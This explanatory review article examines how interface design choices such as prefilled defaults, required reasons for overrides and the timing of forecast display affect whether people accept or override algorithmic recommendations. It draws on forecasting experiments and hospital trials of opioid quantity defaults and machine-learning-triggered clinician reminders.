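# Defaults, Required Reasons and the Timing of Advice: How Design Affects Whether People Follow Algorithmic Recommendations

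## What can a designer change about the way a recommendation is presented?

An algorithmic recommendation is a forecast, score, diagnosis or proposed action that an algorithm gives to a person who makes the final decision. Sales planners, doctors, judges and case workers all receive such recommendations. The tools that produce them range from simple statistical formulas to large language models. The person can usually reject the recommendation, and a final decision that differs from it is called an override.

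Suppose a demand planner at a food manufacturer has to estimate how many cases of a soup the company will sell next month, and her software forecasts 1,400. She can accept that figure, change it to 1,000 because she knows a supermarket chain is about to drop the product, or ignore it and work out her own. The company is considering three designs for her screen. The first fills in the order field with 1,400, which goes to the factory unless she types over it. The second lets her enter any number but asks for a written reason if it differs from the forecast. The third hides the forecast until she has entered her own estimate. The algorithm, the data and her authority to decide are the same in all three.

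A designer can change the choice architecture, which is the way options are arranged and presented, when this affects what people choose without removing options or changing their pay. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) calls the person who arranges the options a "choice architect" and gives the example of a school cafeteria director. Children take more of whatever food is at eye level or at the ends of the line, and the director has to put the food somewhere. A software designer also has to decide where and when a forecast appears, or whether it appears at all.

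The company could also get its planners to follow the forecast by forbidding changes, paying a bonus for accuracy, or sending the planners on a statistics course. None of these is choice architecture in the sense used here. An order removes an option, a bonus changes what the planner earns, and a course changes what she knows before she sits down at the screen. This boundary follows the usual definition of a "nudge", a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour predictably. *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings* (Sant'Anna, Vilhelmsson and Wolf, 2021) notes that this definition excludes bans and financial rewards. The boundary is sometimes unclear. A screen that blocks an action until the user meets a condition or gets outside approval (a hard stop) formally leaves the option open, but if approval takes two days, the planner may reasonably regard it as a ban.

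All of this assumes that the planner looks at the forecast. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, distinguish adoption, a person's choice to consult a tool regularly, from reliance, the rate at which the person replaces their initial judgment with the tool's output. A planner who never opens the software has an adoption problem, and a box inside the software asking for her reasons will do little to fix it.

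### Four outcomes

The company employs the planner partly to override recommendations that are wrong. If the supermarket is dropping the soup, 1,400 cases is too many, and her change keeps the factory from making 400 cases that nobody will buy. Whether it was better to follow or override depends on whether the recommendation was right, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows it | The person overrides it |
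|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | The right decision stands | Bad override: the person spoils a right recommendation |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | The algorithm's error goes through | Good override, provided that the person's correction is sound |

The override rate, which is the figure a company can most easily read off its own logs, adds up the right-hand column and so mixes the good with the bad. Suppose two planners each review 100 forecasts, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrides 20. One of them picks out precisely the 20 wrong forecasts and corrects them, and ends with 100 right decisions. Her colleague changes 20 forecasts that were right and lets all the wrong ones through, and ends with 60. Both have an override rate of 20%. If a new screen then halves the overrides of each, without changing which kind they make, the good planner drops to 90 right decisions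 and the poor one climbs to 70. A manager who watches only the rate would record the same success twice. (How to weigh the two kinds of override when one costs more than the other is a further question.)

Sorting real decisions into the four boxes is harder than the table suggests. A sales forecast is almost never exactly right, so it is more sensible to judge an override by whether it brought the final figure closer to actual sales than by whether the original forecast was wrong. In many settings, nobody learns whether the recommendation was right. An employer who rejects an applicant, for example, does not find out how she would have done in the job.

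### Too little reliance and too much

People can rely on an algorithm too much or too little. Algorithm aversion means relying on it less than its accuracy warrants, which leads people to override recommendations they should have followed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied this in five experiments. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well MBA students had done relative to their classmates, using eight facts from each application. Most of them first did 15 practice cases with feedback, in which they saw a statistical model's forecasts, made their own, or did both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on ten further cases.

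The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every condition of every experiment. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the MBA task, and 90–97% larger on a task that involved ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's practice forecasts and a human's, 610 (83%) saw the model do better. When only those who had seen the model do better were compared with people who had not seen it perform, the gap remained statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

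Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people forgiving a model's errors less readily than a human's. Seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in it in all four of those experiments, whereas seeing a human make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. This is discouraging for companies, because every forecasting tool is imperfect and planners will see theirs miss every month. However, participants in the experiments bet on the model or the human before seeing the forecasts, and on the MBA task one bet covered all ten cases. A planner decides product by product after seeing each forecast, so the results are better evidence of when people reject an algorithm altogether than of which individual recommendations they will override.

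Nor do people dislike algorithmic advice as a rule. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants for an estimate, showed them advice, and let them revise. They measured the influence of the advice as a fraction:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A planner who starts at 1,000, sees a forecast of 1,400 and settles on 1,180 has given the forecast a weight of 0.45. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the forecast and 1 if she adopted it. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). The advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so the experimenters could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. Participants gave it a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and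 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The same preference appeared when participants forecast the chart positions of songs and when they guessed whether one stranger would find another attractive. When 119 academics, most of them reached through the mailing list of a learned society for the study of decision making, looked at the materials of the attraction experiment, they predicted the opposite result on average.

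The two sets of findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no information about the algorithm's past performance, and they point out that people in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. People's preference for the algorithm also depends on whose judgment it is compared with. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Someone deciding whether to override an algorithm is always comparing its recommendation with her own opinion.

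Professional experience seems to make people less receptive to advice, though the evidence is more limited. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and when the advice came from an algorithm, they were less accurate than the public. The accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts, so it suggests a possible risk but doesn't reliably show how large it is.

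The word "appreciation" can also mislead, because people can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still underuse it, which counts as algorithm aversion by the definition above. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person picked at random. By their reckoning, participants who wanted to be accurate should have replaced their own guesses with the algorithm's. Participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.34, which was higher than the 0.24 for the human advice but still far too low by that standard.

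Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people accept automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides it into errors of commission and errors of omission. Our planner makes an error of commission if she follows the software and sends 1,400 to the factory even though the supermarket's cancellation letter is on her desk. She makes an error of omission if she misses a coming shortage because the software raised no alert.

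The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues to show how strong the effect can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The AI product did not exist, so these figures describe how doctors respond to advice they believe is algorithmic, and they may not apply to a tool in daily use.

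Such deference is a problem only because some advice is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were without help. Deference is also not inevitable. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is decent evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's text, but weaker evidence of what they would have done with a bad suggestion.

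Algorithm aversion and automation bias call for opposite remedies. A screen that makes people override recommendations less often helps with the first but worsens the second. A single forecasting department may well have both problems, sometimes in the same person on different days.

### Three designs

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. When the order field already contains the forecast of 1,400, the default is to accept it. This affects the planner at the moment she commits to an order, because following the forecast takes no action and overriding it does. Thaler and colleagues expect many people to keep the default out of laziness, fear or distraction, especially if it looks like the normal or recommended choice. They also argue that a designer can rarely avoid having a default, because something must happen when the user does nothing. The main alternative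 is required choice, where the field stays empty and the planner cannot proceed until she fills it. This avoids favouring either figure, but she has to do the work for every product, including the hundreds on which she has no opinion. A filled-in field also means that she sees the algorithm's number before she has thought of one herself.

A required reason acts later, after the planner has decided to depart from the forecast but before the override takes effect. Sant'Anna and colleagues list it among nudges as "accountable justification". The requirement can be one-sided, so that only overriding calls for a reason, or two-sided, so that accepting does too. A one-sided requirement adds friction, meaning extra effort, time or explanation that a design attaches to one course of action. It might work in two ways. Writing the reason down may lead the planner to notice that she doesn't have one,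 which should mainly stop bad overrides. Or she may simply not want to type, in which case good overrides will disappear along with the bad. This ambiguity is related to an old complaint, repeated in *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?*, that the usual description of a nudge lumps together devices that work on automatic habits and devices that make people deliberate. A required reason is meant to make the planner think about her decision, whereas a default can work even if she is paying no attention.

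Of these design choices, timing can take effect earliest, while the planner is still forming her judgment. In a one-step workflow, she sees the product's sales history and the forecast together. In a two-step workflow, she records a provisional estimate before seeing the forecast and may revise her estimate afterwards. The extra step is meant to reduce anchoring, the influence of an earlier value on a later judgment. A planner who has already read a forecast of 1,400 may find it hard to arrive at 1,000 on her own, and the company then loses independent scrutiny of the forecast, meaning review by someone whose judgment the forecast has not shaped. The designer can also show the forecast only when a planner clicks to see it, or only for products where the software has a good record.

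## Does starting from the algorithm's forecast stop people from making it worse?

When the planner at the soup company opens her order screen, the algorithm's forecast of 1,400 is already filled in, but she can still change it to 1,000. The company hopes she will leave the forecast alone when she has nothing to add, and correct it when she knows that a supermarket is about to drop the soup. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why people keep defaults.

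### Why people leave a default alone

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, name three mechanisms: ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease means that keeping the default saves effort. Typing four digits takes almost no effort, but to decide which digits to type, the planner must look up last year's sales and check the promotion calendar. If she handles several hundred products, she will do this only where she expects it to matter. Ease should therefore remove mostly casual changes, as long as she can tell in advance which products deserve attention. She can't always tell. If she would have found the supermarket's letter only while working out her own figure, the filled-in field prevents a good override.

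Endorsement means that people read a default as advice from whoever set it. A field prefilled with 1,400 suggests that the company considers that a sensible order. Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024), in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, add that keeping a default reduces personal liability. If the soup runs out, the planner can say she did what the system proposed. This mechanism has little to do with how good the forecast is, so she is equally protected from blame when 1,400 is badly wrong.

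Endowment is harder to see. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and according to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. A default can become that reference point. Suppose that cutting the order has an even chance of saving the company $4,000 in unsold soup or costing it $3,000 in missed sales. On average the cut is worth $500. But if a dollar lost feels twice as bad as a dollar gained feels good, the cut feels like

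0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × 2 × $3,000 = −$1,000

and she leaves the 1,400 where it is. With an empty field, neither figure would have been the status quo, and she might have compared them on more equal terms. In this example the default has prevented a change that was worth making. She would still make the change if she were nearly certain about the supermarket, so endowment mainly holds back overrides whose benefit is modest or doubtful.

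None of these mechanisms detects whether the forecast is right, so if a default removes more bad overrides than good ones, it is because the planner knows fairly well where her information is better than the algorithm's.

### How large are default effects?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice, where the desired option takes effect unless the person declines it, with an opt-in version, where the person has to ask for it. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the average increase was about 27 percentage points.

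The results varied widely around that average. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Chance differences between samples could account for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects in consumer decisions and smaller ones in environmental decisions. Their effects were also larger when they worked through endorsement or endowment.

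A forecasting department should probably expect a change of less than 27 points from filling in its order fields. Jachimowicz and colleagues compared defaults in opposite directions and left out studies that compared a default with a forced choice. The planner's alternative to a filled field is an empty one, which is a smaller contrast. Many of the best-known default studies also concern decisions people rarely make, such as whether to register as an organ donor or join a pension plan, whereas the planner sees the same default all day.

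*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found, in four experiments and a small meta-analysis, that defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they took longer. If this carries over to forecasting, a filled-in field will most influence planners who are rushing. They are probably making careless changes, which the default might prevent, but they are also the least likely to notice a wrong forecast.

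Researchers also dispute whether published studies overstate the effects of nudges. If journals are more likely to print studies that find an effect, the average of the printed studies will be too high. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of many kinds of nudges and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a set of models that estimate and correct for this bias, and got an average of 0.04. Szászi and colleagues corrected the same average to −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, report a similar result for studies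 of climate measures that offer people no reward.

The correction weakens the case for defaults less than the letter's title suggests. Mertens and colleagues had placed defaults in a category they called "structure", together with other changes to how options are arranged. Maier and colleagues lowered the average effect for this category from 0.58 to 0.12 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.43) and call the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23. They also found signs that effects differ between nudges, so some may work even if the average is close to zero. Data Colada had criticised averaging such different interventions, and Maier and colleagues accepted in the *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that this was an important issue.

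Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own, narrower collection for publication bias and found the opposite pattern. They estimated that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and adding these raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution because one of their tests can mislead when results vary this much. It is fair to conclude that defaults often change what people choose, but no particular effect size is reliable. All of these figures measure uptake, so they don't show whether anyone decided better.

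### Three ways to protect a sales forecast

*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) reports an experiment that measured accuracy directly. It used time series in which foreseeable special events, such as price promotions, disturb a regular pattern. The statistical method can project the regular pattern, and the human forecaster can estimate what the event will add. Earlier research had found that people change reliable statistical forecasts for no good reason, yet ignore the forecast when it would be an ideal baseline for an adjustment.

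Goodwin tested three remedies. Suppose that the software forecasts 1,400 cases and the planner expects a promotion to sell another 500.

Under the default design, the forecast of 1,400 stands unless she asks to change it, and she can then enter 1,900. Under the reason design, she can enter 1,900 but has to record why. Under the adjustment design, she enters 500 as a change to the forecast, without entering a total.

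The default and reason designs both led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. The adjustment design was less successful.

This is the most relevant result for the soup company, because the task gave people good reasons to override some forecasts and no reason to override others. A design that only suppressed changes would have helped in ordinary months and done harm in months with a promotion. Accuracy improved, so the benefit must have outweighed any such harm. However, average accuracy can improve even if the default prevents some useful overrides. For example, if the default stops a planner from making sixteen pointless changes in quiet months, each of which would have added 50 cases of error, but also leads her to leave out one promotion worth 500 cases, total error falls by 300 cases even though the factory misses the promotion.

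The result for adjustments was weaker, even though asking for an adjustment puts the statistical forecast at the centre of the task. With a forecast of 1,400, entering "+500" is arithmetically the same decision as entering "1,900". One plausible explanation is that a box for adjustments still invites an adjustment every month, while the default and reason designs make it easier to do nothing. If so, having people start from the algorithm's number isn't enough unless leaving it alone is also less work than changing it.

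The default design filled in the forecast and added friction by requiring an explicit request to change it. A company that fills in the forecast but lets planners type over it leaves out the second feature Goodwin tested.

### Limiting how far people can move the forecast

Some companies might prefer a stricter design that limits how far the planner can adjust the forecast. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in four experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Their earlier work had shown people rejecting a model after seeing it make mistakes, and they suspected that one thing people dislike about using a model is being unable to step in when it looks wrong.

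In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants knew that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups chose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept all its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount. A fourth group saw each of the model's forecasts and used it as they liked, without choosing in advance. The three groups that were free to adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the group that had to accept all or none of them.

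Letting people adjust the model's forecasts made them more likely to choose it, but the size of the permitted adjustment made surprisingly little difference. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Those who chose the model adjusted its forecasts by less than the limit on average, by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles respectively.

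Just seeing the model's forecasts also kept people closer to them. In the first experiment, participants who could change the forecasts as much as they liked ended up 8.2 percentiles away from the model on average, compared with 18.7 for participants who forecast without seeing them. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the first group anchored on the model's forecasts and so avoided very large errors.

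Even so, people who started from the model's forecast tended to make it worse. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten forecasts. People who could change the model's forecasts as much as they liked made significantly larger errors than those who had to use them unchanged.

| Method chosen for the second ten forecasts | Average error, in percentiles |
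|---|---|
| The model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts, without seeing the model's | 24.5 |

Participants chose which of these rows they fell into, so some of the differences may reflect the kinds of people who made each choice. The comparison between menus is safer, and it shows that participants whose menu included the limited changes did better than those whose menu offered unlimited changes instead.

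Limiting how many forecasts people could change worked less reliably than limiting how much they could change each one. When 1,040 people ranked American states by departing airline passengers, 77% accepted the model if they could overrule ten of its 20 forecasts. They then made such large changes that, as a group, they were no more accurate than people who faced the all-or-nothing choice.

These experiments have a serious limitation for the soup company. Participants had the same facts as the model, so they could rarely have had a sound reason to depart from it, and a limit on changes could block few good overrides. The company's planner has information that the software lacks. With a limit of 10% she could lower 1,400 only to 1,260, and the factory would still make 260 cases that nobody wants. Dietvorst and colleagues recognise this problem. They cite company data in which experts' large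 adjustments reduced error while their small ones did not help, and they suggest that allowing a few unlimited changes may be better in such settings. A limit is also a restriction rather than choice architecture, because it removes the option of entering 1,000.

A gentler approach preserves the planner's freedom and makes the algorithm look better by comparison. Marketing researchers have found that people sometimes choose an option more often when a similar but clearly inferior one is also available, which they call the decoy effect. Lorenz (2022), in *Impact of the Decoy Effect on Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with 160 students in a ten-round investment game. In each round, students could decide for themselves whether to invest in a fictional share or delegate the decision to an automated adviser that was right 70% of the time. Half of the students could also choose a second adviser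 that was right only 60% of the time.

Adding the inferior adviser made almost no difference. Students chose the better adviser in 42.25% of decisions when it stood alone and in 42.63% when the inferior one accompanied it. When they decided for themselves, they were right only 44% of the time. Students who always decided for themselves earned €5.12 on average, against €7.27 for those who always delegated. Lorenz calls the absence of a decoy effect surprising because the effect is normally reliable, but he also cites a study that found significant decoy effects in only 11 of 91 comparisons. The null result may therefore reflect a fragile effect as much as a stubborn aversion to algorithms. It suggests that putting a worse forecast beside a good one is not a promising way to get people to follow the good one.

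### When the forecast is poor

So far the algorithm has been more accurate than the people using it. If it is less accurate than they are, any design that keeps them close to its forecast makes their forecasts less accurate, unless they can tell that the algorithm is worse.

In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) showed 288 students at Osaka University graphs of twelve months of share prices and asked them to forecast the price 30 days later. Each student made a forecast, saw an algorithm's forecast, and then gave a final answer. One group had a good algorithm, with an average error of 4.9% according to the instructions, and the other had a bad one, with a stated error of 18.4%. The students' own forecasts in the practice rounds were off by about 8%, which was worse than the good algorithm but much better than the bad one.

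The researchers measured reliance by weight on advice, from 0 (ignoring the algorithm) to 1 (adopting its forecast). These were the averages when students could give any number as their final answer:

| What students had experienced beforehand | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Ten practice graphs, with their own results | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Ten practice graphs, with their own and the algorithm's results | 0.48 | 0.17 |

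Without practice, students moved about halfway to the algorithm's forecast whether it was good or bad, and the small difference between the two was not statistically significant. They knew the algorithm's average error but not their own, so they had little basis for judging it. Someone who has never tried to predict a share price may not realize that an error of 18.4% is very bad.

Practice helped students to distinguish the algorithms, mostly by teaching them to distrust the bad one, but they still relied on it too much. This was clearest in a version of the task where students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. After practice with their own results, students with the bad algorithm had an average error of 6.6% in their first forecasts and 7.8% in their final answers, so they would have done better to ignore the algorithm. Students with the good algorithm reduced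 their average error from 6.8% to 6.1%.

The students in Tse and colleagues' study committed to a number of their own before they saw the algorithm's, so the study didn't test a default. The result is still worrying for defaults, because the students moved halfway to a bad forecast even though they had their own figure to compare it with. A planner who finds a bad forecast already filled in, and has no figure of her own, seems unlikely to resist it better. A company could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by showing her how far off her own past forecasts were, next to the same figure for the software.

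### What repeated use does to a default

The experience planners gain can also lead them to make worse decisions. In an online experiment by Roth and colleagues, 180 people each made 100 choices between two keys, one of them labelled "recommended default for most users". After every choice, the screen showed what both keys had paid. Following the recommendation was always better on average, but the researchers varied how it was better.

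For one group, the recommended key paid 0.1 points more than the other key every time. For the other group, it worked like insurance. The unmarked key paid 1 point more in 90% of trials and 10 points less in the remaining 10%, so its average advantage was

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points

and people who took it lost slightly in the long run.

At the start, 73% of participants accepted the recommendation. Over the 100 trials, the group for whom it always paid more accepted it 88% of the time. The group for whom it worked like insurance accepted it only 36% of the time, worse than the 50% they would have reached by pressing keys at random. They had learned to avoid the recommended key.

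Roth and colleagues explain this by assuming that people judge a default by a few past cases. If a disaster happens one time in ten and the planner recalls five cases, the chance that at least one was a disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The other 59% of the time, she remembers only cases in which the recommendation left her worse off.

Stock forecasting has many recommendations of this kind. Software that orders a little extra to guard against rare shortages will look wasteful in most months, and a planner who trims the order will usually seem to have been right. Her overrides still lose money overall if the occasional shortage costs more than all the savings, but she will take a long time to learn this from experience. The software could show her results over several years instead of last month's.

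The reversal may not happen everywhere. In the experiment, the safe key moved between left and right at random, so people needed the label to avoid it consistently. When the researchers simulated a version with the safe key always in the same place, their model predicted that the label would still help slightly at the end of 100 trials, raising the choice of that key from 40% to 46%. Dietvorst and colleagues also found a more encouraging result on experience in their fourth experiment. People who had been free to modify the model's forecasts in the first half were more willing to use the model unchanged in the second half (30%, against 12% of those who had not been free to).

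The second experiment by Roth and colleagues, with 165 new participants, comes closest to showing what preselection adds to a recommendation. The computer had already selected the recommended option, and participants had to act to reject it. Initial acceptance was 90%, compared with 73% when people had to click on the recommended key themselves. Over all 100 trials, acceptance was almost the same as without preselection, at 89% where the recommendation always paid more and 33% where it worked like insurance. The comparison is rough because it is between two separate studies. The choices were also abstract gambles in which participants knew nothing that the recommendation had missed.

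None of these experiments isolates the effect of filling in the order field with an algorithm's forecast. To do that, researchers would have to show all planners the same forecast but fill it in for only half of them. They would also need to include some months when planners know about a promotion or a lost customer and some when they know nothing extra, and count good and bad overrides separately. Goodwin's experiment used the right kind of task, but it tested the filled-in forecast only in combination with the explicit request.

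## What do defaults do when an algorithm recommends care in a hospital?

Medical researchers have come closer than forecasting researchers to isolating the effect of a default, because hospitals can change the preset entries in electronic health records at some clinics and leave them alone at others. Clinicians use this software to read notes, write prescriptions and order tests, and it has many such entries. A preset entry can be a fixed value, an action or a piece of text, and what a clinician has to do to reject it varies considerably among these types.

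The simplest default is a fixed value. For example, a doctor opens a prescription for a painkiller and finds "10 tablets" already in the quantity field. The doctor can opt out by typing another number, as with the soup company's order field.

A hospital can also preset an action and let a prediction trigger it. Software scores patients in the background, and when a score passes some threshold, the clinician gets an email or inbox message saying that a reminder will go out or a nurse will phone the patient. The action goes ahead unless the clinician opts out by ticking a box or replying in time, even if the clinician never opens the message.

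A language model can draft a reply to a patient's question, which the doctor can edit instead of writing her own. This isn't strictly a default, because nothing reaches the patient until she sends it. If she discards the draft, she loses only the time she spent reading it. But starting from a draft may keep her from thinking of things it leaves out.

### Ten tablets for everyone

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a fixed default quantity for opioid prescriptions at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx. At half of the sites, the quantity field for a new opioid prescription was pre-filled with 10 tablets. The other sites kept their old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank. Doctors in both groups could enter any number. The trial covered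 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients.

At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, presumably because doctors were becoming more careful with opioids anyway. Only the difference between the two rises is due to the default. This difference was 8.2 percentage points (15.8 − 7.6), or 7.6 after the researchers adjusted for differences between sites, doctors and patients. A hospital that only compared its prescriptions before and after the change would have overestimated the default's effect by a factor of about two.

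This is a useful benchmark for what a filled-in field does in ordinary medical work. It is well below the 27 points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found on average for yes-or-no choices, and the average prescription shrank by only about two tablets. But the effect lasted. Relative to the other sites, the share of small prescriptions was a further 2 points higher over the following year than in the first six months. Roth and colleagues found that people learned to avoid a recommended default, but their participants saw after every choice what the alternative would have paid, whereas doctors rarely learn what would have happened if they had prescribed a different number of tablets.

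The trial tested a default, not an algorithm. The field showed ten tablets for every patient, which the researchers judged to be three to five days' supply for most people, so a doctor had to notice for herself when somebody needed more. Overall, patients at the sites with the new default were not significantly more likely to need another prescription within 30 days, or to visit a clinic or hospital. In an exploratory analysis, however, the default raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 points and emergency visits by 1.7 points for the more tightly controlled opioids, a class that includes oxycodone, relative to its effect for the other drugs. Some of those patients may have needed a larger first prescription, in which case the default had prevented a good override. The result could also be chance, because the analysis compared several subgroups and outcomes.

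Choosing the right default number matters as much as having a default. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, studied 237 young people having their tonsils out. The default fell from 30 opioid doses to 12, based on how many doses patients reported taking. They found a much larger effect, of 46 percentage points, but the study was not randomised, so other differences may explain part of it.

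### Reminders about patients who may be dying

Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months, according to earlier research cited in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020). Most people with cancer die without a documented discussion of what they want from treatment. Manz and colleagues tried to increase the number of "serious illness conversations", structured talks about how a patient understands the prognosis and what matters most to them.

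The system ran weekly at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. Every Thursday, a machine-learning model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician then received an email showing how many of these conversations she had held in the past four weeks and how that compared with her colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six of her highest-risk patients, excluding anyone whose predicted risk was below 10%. She could tick a box to decline a reminder about a patient. If she didn't, she received a text message on the morning of the appointment suggesting that she consider having the conversation.

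So the default covered only the text message. A clinician who did nothing got a reminder, but the conversation with her patient didn't happen unless she started it. This is a weaker intervention than the default of ten tablets, which the patient receives unless the doctor changes the number.

A stepped-wedge trial tested the system. All clinics began with their usual practice, and every four weeks some of them switched to the new system, in random order. Clinics that had not yet switched served as the comparison group. The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients between June and November 2019. Among encounters with high-risk patients, 3.6% had a documented conversation before the switch and 15.2% had one after it. The difference was still 11.6 percentage points after adjusting for clinic and calendar period.

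It is hard to say how much of this increase is due to the default. Clinicians had already been receiving weekly emails comparing them with their peers for about a year before the trial, so simply receiving such emails can't explain the increase. But the new system introduced a rewritten email, the list of names and the text messages all at once. Manz and colleagues suspect that the opt-out texts may have mattered most and acknowledge that their trial cannot separate the effects of the parts.

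Some evidence suggests that the texts did not cause most of the increase in conversations. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and also counted conversations with patients whom the model had not classed as high risk. Clinicians received no texts about these patients, yet the share of these patients' encounters that included a conversation rose from 0.9% to 3.0%. After adjustment, the odds of a conversation were 2.07 times as high as before for these patients and 2.62 times as high for high-risk patients. The increase in percentage points was far larger for high-risk patients, but the proportional increase was not very different. Either the emails caused much of the increase, since they reported conversations with all patients, or the weekly list got clinicians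 into the habit of thinking about prognosis.

A later trial will partly separate the components. Its protocol, *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*, describes a plan to compare messages to clinicians, messages to patients, both, and neither, with 166 clinicians and about 5,500 high-risk patients. The trial will show whom to contact, but it won't isolate the effect of the default, because the clinicians' messages again combine the model's list with a comparison to peers.

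Even with the new system, about 85% of the encounters with high-risk patients ended without a documented conversation. The researchers mention lack of time, conversations that clinicians didn't record in the right place, and patients whom the model had wrongly classed as high risk. Only the last would justify an override, and the records don't show how common it was. As a rough measure of the model's accuracy, 35% of the patients it had classed as high risk had died by the end of the follow-up, compared with 3.4% of the others. But because the second group was much larger, it still accounted for 622 of the 1,417 deaths. The extra conversations with patients whom the model had missed may therefore have been among the most useful.

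### Referrals that go ahead unless someone objects

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a much stronger default. Palliative care is specialist help with the symptoms and strain of serious illness, and patients can have it alongside cancer treatment. The researchers randomised 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive cancers. The algorithm added up points for risk factors that the researchers had taken from national guidelines, and did not use machine learning.

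Each Sunday, the algorithm selected eligible patients with appointments in the coming week, and research staff checked their charts for mistakes. At the clinics with the new system, the clinician then received a message explaining why the patient qualified. She could opt out by replying, and was asked to give a reason if she did. If she did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient, used a prepared script to offer a palliative care visit, and booked it if the patient agreed.

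Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients at these clinics had completed a visit, compared with 8.3% at the clinics with usual care. Clinicians in both groups received reports comparing their referral rates with those of their peers, so the reports do not explain the gap.

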